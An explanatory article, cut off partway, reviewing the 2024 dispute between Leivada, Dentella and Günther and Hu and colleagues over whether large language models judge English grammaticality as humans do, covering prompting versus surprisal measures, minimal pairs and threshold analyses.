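# Three caveats on comparing the language abilities of large language models and humans: the 2024 paper by Leivada, Dentella and Günther

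## What experiments set off the dispute?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. They write fluent English, and researchers disagree about how far that fluency resembles a human speaker's command of grammar. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, describe three ways in which a comparison of models with people can mislead:

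- *Unlicensed generalizations*: a researcher takes a good result on one task as a sign of general ability, because it would be one in a person.
- *The human-like paradox*: a researcher calls a model human-like without comparable data from humans.
- *Double standards*: a researcher gives models and people different tests, or marks the same test differently.

Their paper is a forum article, a kind of discussion piece, in volume 18 of the journal *Biolinguistics*. At the time, Evelina Leivada worked at the Autonomous University of Barcelona and the Catalan research institution ICREA, Vittoria Dentella worked at Rovira i Virgili University in Tarragona, and Fritz Günther worked at Humboldt University in Berlin.

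The article grew out of an exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In December 2023 the same three researchers published an experiment there in which language models did badly at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, started from the same sentences and reached the opposite conclusion. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) briefly defended the experiment in *Reply to Hu et al*, and the *Biolinguistics* article expands that defence. The longer article came out first, on 19 April 2024, and PNAS published the letter by Hu and colleagues and the short reply on 26 August.

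Cedric Boeckx and Kleanthes Grohmann started *Biolinguistics*, a journal on the biological foundations of language, in 2007 (Grohmann, 2015, *Biolinguistics for Biolinguistics*). Boeckx co-supervised Leivada's doctoral thesis at the University of Barcelona, *The Nature and Limits of Variation across Languages and Pathologies* (2015). He stepped down as co-editor in 2014 and did not co-write the 2024 article. Leivada was on the journal's editorial team in 2024, according to *Biolinguistics End-of-Year Notice 2024* (Grohmann, Kambanaros and colleagues, 2024), but another member, Patrick Trettenbrein, handled the article.

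### Probability, grammaticality and acceptability

Give a language model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and it returns a probability for every word that might follow. The example comes from Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A model that has picked up English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Multiply the probabilities of all the words in a sentence, each given the words before it, and the product is the probability of the sentence. Such products are tiny, so researchers work with the negative logarithm, which they call surprisal:

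$$\text{surprisal}(w_1 \dots w_n) = -\log P(w_1 \dots w_n) = -\sum_{i} \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Less likely sentences have a higher total surprisal.

A sentence is grammatical if it breaks no rule of the language, and acceptable if it sounds fine to a speaker. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, show that a sentence can be either one without the other. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many people, but it is ungrammatical because it compares numbers of people without giving a second group to count. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" sounds like nonsense but is grammatical, with the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish". Nobody can observe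 grammaticality directly, so linguists infer it largely from what speakers accept. This makes the correct answers on a grammar test less certain than those on an arithmetic test.

A sentence's surprisal can depend on its content as well as its grammar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a higher surprisal to "The moons emerge", which is correct, than to "The moon emerge", which is not. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because people on Earth have more occasion to write about one moon than about several. To exclude such influences, researchers compare minimal pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", which differ in one grammatical feature but carry the same message. A model that has learned the rule should therefore assign the correct sentence a lower surprisal.

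Linguists also distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. For example, "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is grammatical, and an English speaker's competence covers it because it only places one familiar kind of clause inside another. Readers still stumble over it because they have to remember three nouns until they reach the verbs.

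Researchers disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance makes sense for a language model. Hu and Levy suggest looking for competence in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and for performance in its written answers to questions. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they discuss, holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, since more time would not help it recover from an error. Hu and Levy answer that models correct errors when they can write out their reasoning first or when the prompt contains worked examples.

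Hu and Levy's own experiments gave them a reason to distinguish a model's probabilities from its answers to prompts. They tested six models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on minimal pairs from two standard collections. In one condition, they compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. In others, they asked the model whether a sentence was good English or which of two sentences was better. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best accuracy. Prompting worked better when the question included both sentences than when it included only one, at least for the models that scored above chance. Hu and Levy concluded that a bad result from prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a particular piece of grammatical knowledge.

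### The experiment of 2023

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) prompted three OpenAI models with the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They tested text-davinci-002 (davinci2) in November 2022, text-davinci-003 (davinci3) in January 2023 and ChatGPT in February 2023. OpenAI has long since superseded all three, so the results are now of historical interest, but the dispute over how to interpret them continues.

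The test had 80 sentences on eight points of English grammar, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each:

- plural attraction, where a nearby noun tempts the writer into the wrong verb form
- anaphora, here the use of words like "themselves"
- center embedding, as in the sentence about the patient and the nurse
- comparatives, of the kind that produced the Russia sentence
- intrusive resumption, a superfluous pronoun inside a clause
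- negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar setting
- the order of adjectives
- the order of adverbs

Much of this list comes from research on grammatical illusions, which are sentences that fool human readers, so the test was not easy. Each model received each sentence ten times, in random order, for a total of 800 answers per model and 2,400 in all.

Dentella and colleagues used the repetitions to compare how stable the answers were. They reasoned that a person may answer inconsistently because of fatigue or a lapse of attention, but that a model has neither. In their view, a model that has learned a rule should apply it every time, so its answers should be at least as stable as a person's.

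For comparison, they recruited 80 native speakers of English through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. People saw the same question and pressed C for correct or N for not correct. Each person judged ten sentences on a single phenomenon, ten times each, and completed ten control trials with two very easy sentences. The median session took about nine minutes. Testing each person on one phenomenon kept the task short, but people repeatedly saw good and bad examples of the same construction and could work out what the test was about. The models received all eight phenomena shuffled together.

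Overall, the models were right 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Exactly half of the sentences were grammatical, so the last two columns below can be calculated from the two before them.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers | Accuracy on grammatical sentences | Accuracy on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 0.590 | 60.0% | about 0.69 | about 0.49 |
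| davinci3 | 0.556 | 89.1% | about 0.95 | about 0.17 |
| ChatGPT | 0.570 | 75% | about 0.82 | about 0.32 |

The three overall accuracies do not differ reliably, but the models differ in how often they answered "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the grammatical sentences, 0% on the ungrammatical ones and 50% overall, and davinci3 came fairly close to that. None of the models beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues also computed d′, a statistic that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a bias towards one answer. It was 0.63, where zero means no ability, so the models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but only weakly.

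The results varied by construction. The models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences only for plural attraction. They performed at chance on grammatical center-embedded sentences, even though they tended to answer "yes". Dentella and colleagues take this as a sign that the models track which words tend to follow one another but miss the underlying structure.

People and models did not differ reliably on the grammatical sentences. The whole gap was on the ungrammatical ones, where people did far better.

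### Two measures of stability

Dentella and colleagues measured wavering in two ways. An oscillation is an answer that differs from the previous answer to the same sentence, so ten repetitions allow at most nine oscillations. The number of deviations is the number of times the less frequent answer occurs, so it can never exceed five. They illustrate the measures with four sequences of "yes" (Y) and "no" (N):

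| Ten answers to one sentence | Oscillations | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| YYYYYYYYYN | 1 | 1 |
| YYYYNYYYYY | 2 | 1 |
| YYYYYNNNNN | 1 | 5 |
| YNYNYNYNYN | 9 | 5 |

The sequence YYYYYNNNNN could come from someone who changed their mind once, halfway through. It has a single oscillation, but the answers split five to five, which gives the maximum of five deviations. YNYNYNYNYN also has five deviations, but the answer flips at every step, which gives nine oscillations. Both measures are needed because a single change of mind can produce as many deviations as constant flipping. Counting only oscillations would also miss a difference, since one slip at the end produces the same count as a lasting change of mind.

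Across all models, the estimated chance of an oscillation was between 18% and 26%, and each sentence had an average of 1.84 deviations. The most stable answers came from davinci3 on grammatical sentences, but Dentella and colleagues point out that a model that nearly always answers "yes" will look stable even if it cannot tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The least stable answers came from davinci2 on ungrammatical sentences, where one answer did not predict the next.

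For that case the estimated number of deviations lay between 2.83 and 3.77. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the less frequent side comes up 3.77 times on average, so the top of the interval matches pure chance. Dentella and colleagues infer that the model still leaned towards one of the two answers because the estimate is below five, but this is weak evidence, since ten random answers would rarely split five to five.

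Part of the inconsistency in the answers also comes from how people run these models. Dentella and colleagues used the default settings, under which the software draws each answer at random from the model's probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability $p$ and the draws are independent, two successive answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 90%, that is 18%. Some inconsistency can therefore occur even when a model fairly strongly favours one answer, and a different setting would have removed most of it without changing anything the model had learned.

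Removing the inconsistency in the models' answers would not have fixed their accuracy scores. When Dentella and colleagues kept only the more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, which showed that the inconsistency had masked some of the bias toward "yes". Accuracy rose on grammatical sentences and fell on ungrammatical ones.

Repetition generally did not help the models. Davinci2 became less accurate as the repetitions went on. Davinci3's losses on ungrammatical sentences cancelled out its gains on grammatical ones, and only ChatGPT showed a hint of improvement on ungrammatical sentences. The models' answers did not become more stable either, whereas people became both more accurate and more stable. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because people remember their earlier attempts. A model's weights do not change while it answers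 questions, so it can benefit from an earlier attempt only if that attempt is still part of its input.

Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models they tested could not serve as models of the human capacity for language "at their current stage of development". They briefly answered Hu and Levy's objection to prompting. They argued that a model credited with human-like language should be able to do a simple task that humans can do, and that rejecting every such task makes it impossible to refute the claim that the model has human-like language.

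### The reply by Hu and colleagues

Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald, Gary Lupyan, Anna Ivanova and Roger Levy objected that the question tests both a model's grammar and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. People can speak a language well without being able to state its rules, and the same might be true of a model. So in their 2024 letter, Hu and colleagues began by measuring probabilities instead of asking questions.

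For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a counterpart with matching vocabulary that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. A model scored a point when it gave the grammatical sentence in the pair the higher probability. Davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near the maximum for every phenomenon except center embedding. Leivada and colleagues remark in their PNAS reply that, because of the new counterparts, less than half of the material came from the original experiment.

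Center embedding is an exception, because humans also did badly on it in the 2023 experiment, answering correctly 47.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Leivada and Westergaard had described the reason three years earlier. "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" lacks a verb, but readers tend to accept it because they lose track of how many verbs the sentence needs. The 2023 test used ungrammatical sentences like this one. In a later summary for ICREA, Leivada described the judgment task as straightforward for humans, though it was not for center embedding.

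Hu and colleagues then asked whether the probabilities could predict the human answers sentence by sentence. For each sentence that people had judged, they subtracted the surprisal of its counterpart from its own surprisal and correlated the difference with the share of people who had called the sentence correct. The correlation was −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3, negative because fewer people accept the more surprising version of a pair. Squaring these figures shows that the surprisal differences account for about 55% and 45% of the variation between sentences, a strong relation for two models that had seemed barely able to tell good sentences from bad. The human-like paradox concerns whether such a relation between model probabilities and human judgments justifies calling the models "human-like".

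In their letter, Hu and colleagues also question the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had attributed human errors mainly to performance factors such as distraction, along with some variation between speakers. Hu and colleagues looked at individual participants and found patterns that distraction would not produce. On the anaphora sentences, one group of people followed the key and the other accepted everything. The sentences marked wrong in the key use "themselves" for a single person, which many English speakers now do routinely. Likewise, 43% of participants accepted adverb sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as ungrammatical, and that is too many to explain as slips. A low score on such items may mean only that the test-taker speaks a different English from the person who wrote the key. This also makes the models' scores harder to interpret.

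Finally, Hu and colleagues went back to prompting. In the 2023 experiment, people had been told to press one of two keys, while the models could answer freely. Hu and colleagues gave the models the human instructions, including the request to respond with C or N, and added two newer OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The yes-bias disappeared for every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants by the original answer key, although Leivada, Dentella and Günther object to how Hu and colleagues coded some of the models' answers. Davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance, although they had scored near the ceiling on the same constructions when tested by their probabilities.

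## What are the three caveats, and do the arguments hold?

Leivada, Dentella and Günther attribute the two teams' opposite conclusions to three mistakes, and they think Hu and colleagues made all of them. They rarely use the word "competence", and by "performance" they mostly mean a score on a task. But their argument depends on the distinction between competence and performance, because each caveat is about when one can infer what a model knows from its score.

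### Unlicensed generalizations

The first caveat is an argument about what follows from a good result:

1. In people, success on a grammar task goes together with a general command of the language.
2. Nobody has shown that the same holds for language models.
3. So a model's success on the task does not entitle anyone to call its language abilities human-like.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther illustrate this with a clock. A working clock shows the right time, but a stopped clock also does now and then. Inferring that a clock works because it shows the right time is therefore a fallacy, called affirming the consequent.

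Leivada, Dentella and Günther base their clock comparison on Guest and Martin's *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), a critique of how neuroscientists reason from artificial networks to the brain. But Guest and Martin use a different pair of clocks, which look identical and both keep good time, one driven by cogs and the other by a microchip. Someone who opens the digital clock learns nothing about the cogs in the other one.

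Testing a model on more constructions can settle whether it did well by luck, just as looking at a clock again an hour later shows whether it has stopped. But such tests can't establish that the model works as people do, any more than looking at the dials can show which clock has the cogs. Leivada, Dentella and Günther want both kinds of evidence before anyone calls a model human-like. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), which also discusses the two clocks, lists differences that can be identified without a grammar test. Models learn from many orders of magnitude more data than people do, and they have perfect access to thousands of recent words.

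The caveat is logically correct. But scientists mostly weigh evidence rather than deduce, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same form as the fallacy. A stopped clock with a twelve-hour dial is right for one minute in every 720, so a correct reading at a random moment is 720 times likelier from a working clock than from a stopped one. The reading is good evidence, though not proof, that the clock works. Similarly, how much a good grammar score should count depends on how easily a model could get it without knowing the rule. Enough test sentences will rule out guessing, but it is harder to rule out a model that only tracks which words tend to occur together.

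To argue that the letter overgeneralizes, Leivada, Dentella and Günther quote an early version, in which Hu and colleagues wrote that the 2023 data show how well models "capture human behaviors". In the final version, Hu and colleagues changed this to "human linguistic judgments", which is much closer to what they measured. But the caveat about overgeneralizing still applies to their conclusion, which credits the models with "strong and human-like grammatical generalization capabilities" based on eight constructions in one language.

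Leivada, Dentella and Günther also object that Hu and colleagues set up a straw man in a social media post, which summarized the 2023 paper as arguing that language models are not good at language. They say their claim was narrower, about the tested models and one judgment task. The post was too broad, but Dentella and colleagues had also gone beyond that narrow claim when they concluded that the models could not serve as models of the human capacity for language.

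Leivada, Dentella and Günther inferred from models' failures that they lack human-like ability, which looks safer than inferring ability from success. The argument is valid in form, since one failure can refute a general claim. Guest and Martin observe that researchers who compare networks with brains rarely use it. When imperceptible changes to a photo make a network label a panda as a gibbon, these researchers propose to improve the network and do not conclude that it was never a model of human vision. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, find the opposite habit among people who test language models. These people readily infer missing competence from a bad score but don't infer competence from a good one.

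An argument from failure also needs an assumption about the test. Let $H$ stand for "the model has a human-like command of grammar", $T$ for "the task measures that command equally well in models and people", and $O$ for "the model answers as people do". Then

$$(H \land T) \rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O \;\vdash\; \neg H \lor \neg T$$

The models' failure shows that $H$ or $T$ is false, but not which. To conclude that $H$ is false, Dentella and colleagues need independent support for $T$, and most of the dispute is about whether they have it.

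They also need to describe people accurately. Dentella and colleagues assume that humans are "universally good in providing stable and accurate judgments" about their language, but their own participants scored slightly below chance on center embedding. Accuracy on that construction therefore can't be a condition of being human-like.

### The human-like paradox

According to the second caveat, a model can be called human-like on a measure only if humans have been tested on the same measure. Hu and colleagues took probabilities from the models and yes-or-no judgments from people. They had to use different measures because nobody can measure the probability a brain assigns to a sentence, and people are poor at estimating probabilities when asked. Leivada, Dentella and Günther add that Hu and Levy had themselves found that a model's judgments differ from its probabilities. They conclude that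 no human comparison supports the claim that the models are human-like.

This goes too far, because Hu and colleagues did use human data when they correlated the models' probabilities with the answers of the 2023 participants. They didn't have the same kind of measurement for models and humans, but psychologists often lack that too. Leivada, Dentella and Günther themselves note that researchers always have to infer what goes on in a human mind from behaviour, electrical activity or brain scans. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, suggest that the time a person takes to react to a word is a closer human counterpart to its probability. Hu and Levy's finding doesn't rule out the comparison either, because two measurements of one model can disagree while one of them tracks human judgments well. A correlation is a reasonable way to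 find out which one does.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther also suggest another explanation for the correlation. Models may assign higher probability to the sentences people accept simply because such sentences are more common in web text. If the exact test sentences are rare there, the explanation has to rely on common patterns instead. It then matters how abstract those patterns are, which a correlation can't show.

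Much of the confusion comes from the word "human-like", which can mean either that the model has learned the rule or that it behaves as people do. The same finding can support one claim and count against the other.

| Finding | The model has learned the rule | The model behaves as people do |
|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect scores on most minimal pairs | Supports | Unclear without the same test on people |
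| Surprisal differences predict human answers | Some support | Supports |
| GPT-4 beats the human average | Supports | Counts against, on average scores |
| Models and people both do badly on center embedding | Counts against | Supports |

Leivada, Dentella and Günther argue that a model that outperforms people is not human-like either. Their example is naming 100 animals that start with "m" in one minute. They are right that such a model doesn't behave like a person, but being better than people at recognizing grammar is not evidence that it hasn't learned the rule.

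Even as a point about behaviour, the argument needs care, because people differ. On the anaphora sentences, some participants followed the answer key and others accepted every sentence. A model that follows the key will score above the human average while behaving just like the first group. If scores above the human average count against similarity to humans as well as scores below it, then accuracy is the wrong measure of similarity. It is better to compare the pattern of answers across sentences, as Hu and colleagues did with their correlation.

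A digital clock tells the time even though it has no cogs. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. A model with an unusual but general method of addition can add. They also say that evidence about the inner workings of models suggests that models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, though perhaps not in the way linguists' theories describe. The demand for similar reasoning is therefore fair if the claim is that a model works like a person, but too strict if the claim is only that the model has learned English agreement.

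### Double standards

The third caveat rests on the premise that a comparison between people and models is fair only if both are held to the same standard. People judged single sentences, while Hu and colleagues scored the models on pairs. Leivada, Dentella and Günther conclude that scoring on pairs, the easier standard, inflated the models' results. They support this with a reanalysis in which no single surprisal threshold separated good sentences from bad ones much better than chance.

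Hu and colleagues can reply that the pair is there for the researcher's benefit, because subtracting one surprisal from the other removes most of what the two sentences share. Leivada, Dentella and Günther anticipate this reply and argue that if a model needs a comparison to tell good sentences from bad ones, it already differs from people, who don't. That difference is real if the ability at issue is judging a single sentence. But it doesn't show that the model has no knowledge of the rule, since that knowledge could exist even if researchers need a comparison to measure it.

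People's judgments were not free of comparison either, since each participant saw good and bad examples of one construction over and over.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther also object to comparisons on the grounds that grammaticality has no degrees. A sentence either breaks a rule or it doesn't, so they think Hu and Frank are wrong to ask models which of two sentences is "more grammatically correct". They accept questions of degree for people, who also find some sentences more acceptable than others, but they hold that models have no likes or dislikes to report.

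The wording is odd, but the question has a definite answer, because only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. "Which is more prime, 7 or 8?" is odd in the same way, but the answer is still 7. If the wording lowers a model's score on the prompt, that would be one more reason to distrust prompting.

The argument also doesn't quite establish that grammaticality has no degrees. Leivada, Dentella and Günther define an ungrammatical sentence as one with at least one violation, which leaves room for sentences with two. "The keys to the cabinet is on table" breaks one more rule than "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". One can therefore count violations without assuming that a rule can be broken "just a bit". Leivada and colleagues concede in their PNAS reply that grammaticality is "a debated notion", but the case for minimal pairs does not depend on settling that debate.

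The third caveat also applies to the 2023 experiment, in which only the people had to choose between two answers. Hu and colleagues corrected this, but they could not run their preferred test on the newest models because, as Hu and Levy report, OpenAI did not give outsiders access to the probabilities of its chat models. The evidence on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 therefore comes entirely from prompting, a method Hu and colleagues consider inferior.

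### Odd replies and leaked sentences

The instructions asked for C or N, but some models gave other replies. Hu and colleagues excluded one that read "The teacher is going to teach a lesson on the Civil War". They scored another, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as correct because it ended in C. Leivada, Dentella and Günther would count both as errors, since no person would answer like that.

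In their PNAS reply, Leivada and colleagues mention the Karen sentence right after the finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperform people, so a reader could easily assume that one of those two models produced it. They don't name the model there or in the longer article. Hu and colleagues report that the answers they could not code as C or N came from davinci2 and davinci3, where such answers made up 4% of the total. Leivada and colleagues attribute only one peculiar reply to GPT-4, in which it called the same sentence both correct and incorrect.

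A strict grader could reasonably reject the Karen sentence, but people could not have made this kind of error because they had only two keys to press. Comparing the probabilities a model gives to "C" and "N", where those are available, would have limited the model to two choices as well.

In any case, the coding makes little difference. When the three authors recode every odd reply as wrong, people outperform davinci2 and davinci3, which Hu and colleagues had already reported were near chance. The three authors grant that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still do better.

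Another reason they suggest for that success is that the test had leaked. The sentences were online, and people were discussing them on social media, before Hu and colleagues ran their tests. The timing makes this possible, since PNAS published the 2023 paper on 13 December and Hu and colleagues posted the first version of their letter in February 2024. But a leak matters only if the sentences entered the training text of the versions they tested, and Hu and colleagues give neither the versions nor the dates on which their training text ended. The three authors have no direct evidence that these 80 sentences leaked, only the general points that models train on thousands of scientific papers and that companies have reportedly adjusted their models after watching social media. Testing models on new sentences of the same eight types would be a simple check, since a model that had memorized the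 old sentences should do worse on the new ones.

A leak also can't explain everything that changed. According to OpenAI documentation that Hu and Levy cite, the davinci models' training text ended in June 2021, two years before Dentella and colleagues submitted their paper. Yet davinci3 lost its yes-bias when it received the human instructions, so the instructions must have made that difference.

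### Does a failed prompt reveal missing competence?

The clearest evidence that prompting understates a model's knowledge comes from next-word prediction, a simpler task than judging grammar. Hu and Levy compared the probabilities a model gives to the next word of a sentence with those it gives when a prompt quotes the sentence and asks which word is most likely to come next. These models work by predicting the next word, so they certainly contain this information, and the two sets of probabilities would match if prompting retrieved it accurately. They did not match, even on sentences from news articles published in March 2023, which the models were very unlikely to have seen in training. Across four tasks, the match generally got worse as the task and the question became less like plain next-word prediction.

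There were exceptions, including a small model that predicted words best when it received an instruction. Hu and Levy tried only three kinds of prompt, gave no worked examples and tested no chat models. They still recommend prompting for questions that are hard to translate into probabilities.

Hu and Frank took the idea further with a concept from research on children. Children can fail a test because of its task demands, such as understanding the question or remembering a lot at once, even if they have the ability being tested. If task demands also hold back small models, the gap between a demanding test and an undemanding one should be widest for the weakest models and shrink as models improve. Small models that lacked the ability should fail however they are tested.

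They tested 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. On grammar, comparing probabilities generally gave better scores than asking the model which sentence was more correct, and the gap was smaller for larger models. The statistical evidence for this trend is weak (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, hardly showed it. The trend was much clearer for word prediction and for puzzles with number patterns.

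Hu and Frank admit that they define task demands informally. They classed a test as undemanding if it resembled the models' training or limited the possible answers. A model may well score higher on such a test, but that does not prove that the test measures grammar more purely.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther answer that judging whether a sentence is well formed is "extremely easy for humans", so it makes little sense to call it demanding. This does not meet the objection, which is about what the question demands of a model. Millière and Rathkopf discuss letter puzzles that use a reordered alphabet. A person who can see the new alphabet can easily count along it, but a model that counts unreliably may fail the puzzle even if it understands the analogy. A task that is easy for people but hard for models for reasons unrelated to grammar is a poor way to compare their grammar.

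The answer does count against the claim that models behave as people do. If people can readily judge a sentence and a model can't, their behaviour differs, whatever probabilities the model assigns. Hu and colleagues also overstate how demanding the task is when they compare it to articulating the rules of a language. The 2023 question required only a judgment, and Hu and Frank themselves note that children can recognize well-formed sentences without being able to explain the rules.

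A 2024 study by Andrew Lampinen shows how much test conditions can matter. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had earlier found that people beat language models at matching subjects with distant verbs in nested sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no guidance. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. The objection that the examples taught the models something new would also apply to the people, since they had practised too.

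Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under fair testing conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour meets that standard on a given test. They describe a model that can repeat its internal computation before it answers. When the model was asked whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big in a sentence about homemade lamps, it ranked the wrong answer higher after a few repetitions and the right one higher after more. Its earlier performance therefore understated its competence.

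Dentella and colleagues warned in 2023 that such explanations can excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to check these explanations by looking inside the model. For example, researchers found that small networks trained on a form of addition had already learned a general method while memorized answers were still interfering with it. An easier check is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. If the model still fails, that obstacle doesn't explain the failure.

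When Hu and colleagues removed the question for davinci2 and davinci3, the scores rose sharply. Dentella and colleagues' results therefore can't establish that the two models lacked the rules. Whether the higher scores show that the models had learned the rules depends on whether a difference in probability between two sentences measures knowledge of grammar.

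## Can a model's probabilities tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones?

When Hu and colleagues tested davinci2 and davinci3 on minimal pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability nearly every time. Leivada, Dentella and Günther wanted to know whether the same probabilities could identify grammatical sentences without the pairs. If probability tracks grammaticality, they argue, a single surprisal threshold should separate the ungrammatical sentences above it from the grammatical ones below. Their search for this threshold started a second round of the dispute.

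### One cut-off for every sentence

For each model, they picked the threshold that classified the most sentences correctly. On the sentences from the letter, the best accuracy was 0.60 for davinci2 and 0.58 for davinci3, which is better than guessing. When Dentella and colleagues prompted the same models in 2023, the scores were 0.59 and 0.56, so by this measure probabilities have almost no advantage over prompting.

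Leivada, Dentella and Günther then repeated the analysis with probabilities that Hu and Frank had collected from 13 open models. These covered the 2023 materials and BLiMP, a standard collection of about 67,000 English minimal pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The best accuracies were between 0.55 and 0.61. Even these figures are inflated, because the three researchers used the correct answers to choose each threshold. When half the sentences are grammatical, a threshold above every sentence's probability labels them all ungrammatical and still scores 0.50.

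But a model can do badly with a threshold and perfectly on pairs. Here is an invented example with three minimal pairs:

| Pair | Surprisal of the grammatical sentence | Surprisal of the ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 |
| B | 45 | 52 |
| C | 70 | 78 |

The model gets every pair right. But a threshold of 50 wrongly rejects the grammatical sentence at 70 and wrongly accepts the ungrammatical one at 25, so it classifies four of the six sentences correctly. No other threshold does better.

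The same thing happens with any number of pairs $n$ if each pair lies entirely above the one before. A threshold that falls inside pair number $k$ classifies $k$ grammatical sentences and $n-k+1$ ungrammatical ones correctly, so the best accuracy is

$$\frac{k+(n-k+1)}{2n}=\frac{n+1}{2n}$$

This is 67% for three pairs, 55% for ten and 50.5% for a hundred, although the model never gets a pair wrong.

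A bathroom scale has the same limitation. If you weigh the same person twice, it reliably shows whether they have put on a heavy coat, but no single weight separates people with coats from people without. Sentences differ in length and vocabulary as people differ in weight, and every extra word adds to the total surprisal. The threshold analysis therefore shows that surprisal is a poor detector of ungrammaticality in isolated sentences, but not that the models lack the rules.

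### Messages and errors

In October 2025, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, three of whom had signed the letter, offered a theory of why this happens. The journal version came out in 2026 in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how often people want to express its message and on whether they express it correctly:

$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\;\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

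Here $s$ is the string of words and $m$ is an intended message. The variable $g$ is 1 if the speaker follows the rules of the language and 0 if the speaker makes an error. $P(m)$ is how common the message is, $P(g\mid m)$ is the chance that a speaker expressing it makes no error (for $g=1$) or makes one (for $g=0$), and $P(s\mid m,g)$ is the chance that the result is $s$. The sum runs over all messages because the same string can come from different messages. For example, "The moon emerge" could be a failed attempt at "The moon emerges" or at "The moons emerge".

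Hu, Wilcox and colleagues then simplify. They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, that errors are rare, with a probability of about $\varepsilon$, and that there are $K$ different errors a speaker could make. For a pair of sentences with the same message, this gives approximately

$$\text{surprisal}(\text{grammatical})\approx-\log P(m)$$

$$\text{surprisal}(\text{ungrammatical})\approx-\log P(m)+\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

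A grammatical error adds a penalty to a sentence's surprisal. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in 100 comes out wrong and there are ten equally likely ways to get it wrong. The penalty is then $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits. Minimal pairs work because both sentences carry the same message, so subtracting one surprisal from the other leaves only the penalty. When the sentences are unrelated, the difference also depends on how rare each message is, and a correct sentence with a message 1,000 times rarer will be just as surprising as the faulty one.

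Their example combines "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges" into eight strings. Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2's average surprisal is lower for these three than for the other five, even though it is lower for the faulty "The moon emerge" than for the correct "The moons emerge".

Those two strings differ by one letter, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues count them among the seven minimal pairs in the set. But comparing their probabilities gives the wrong answer, because a reader would take "The moon emerge" as a slip for "The moon emerges", which doesn't mean the same thing as the other string in the pair. Changing only one word is therefore not enough to make a pair fair, and the researcher also has to judge what the faulty sentence was probably meant to express.

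Hu, Wilcox and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language. One was that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, since both depend on the same message. They did in both languages, and the correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences were less similar in meaning.

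They also predicted that the larger the difference in probability within a pair, the larger the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences, and this held too. People had rated each sentence on its own, on a seven-point scale, so the correlation does not depend on showing them pairs. The theory implies that this correlation should also weaken as the two sentences' meanings diverge, which it did in English but not clearly in Chinese.

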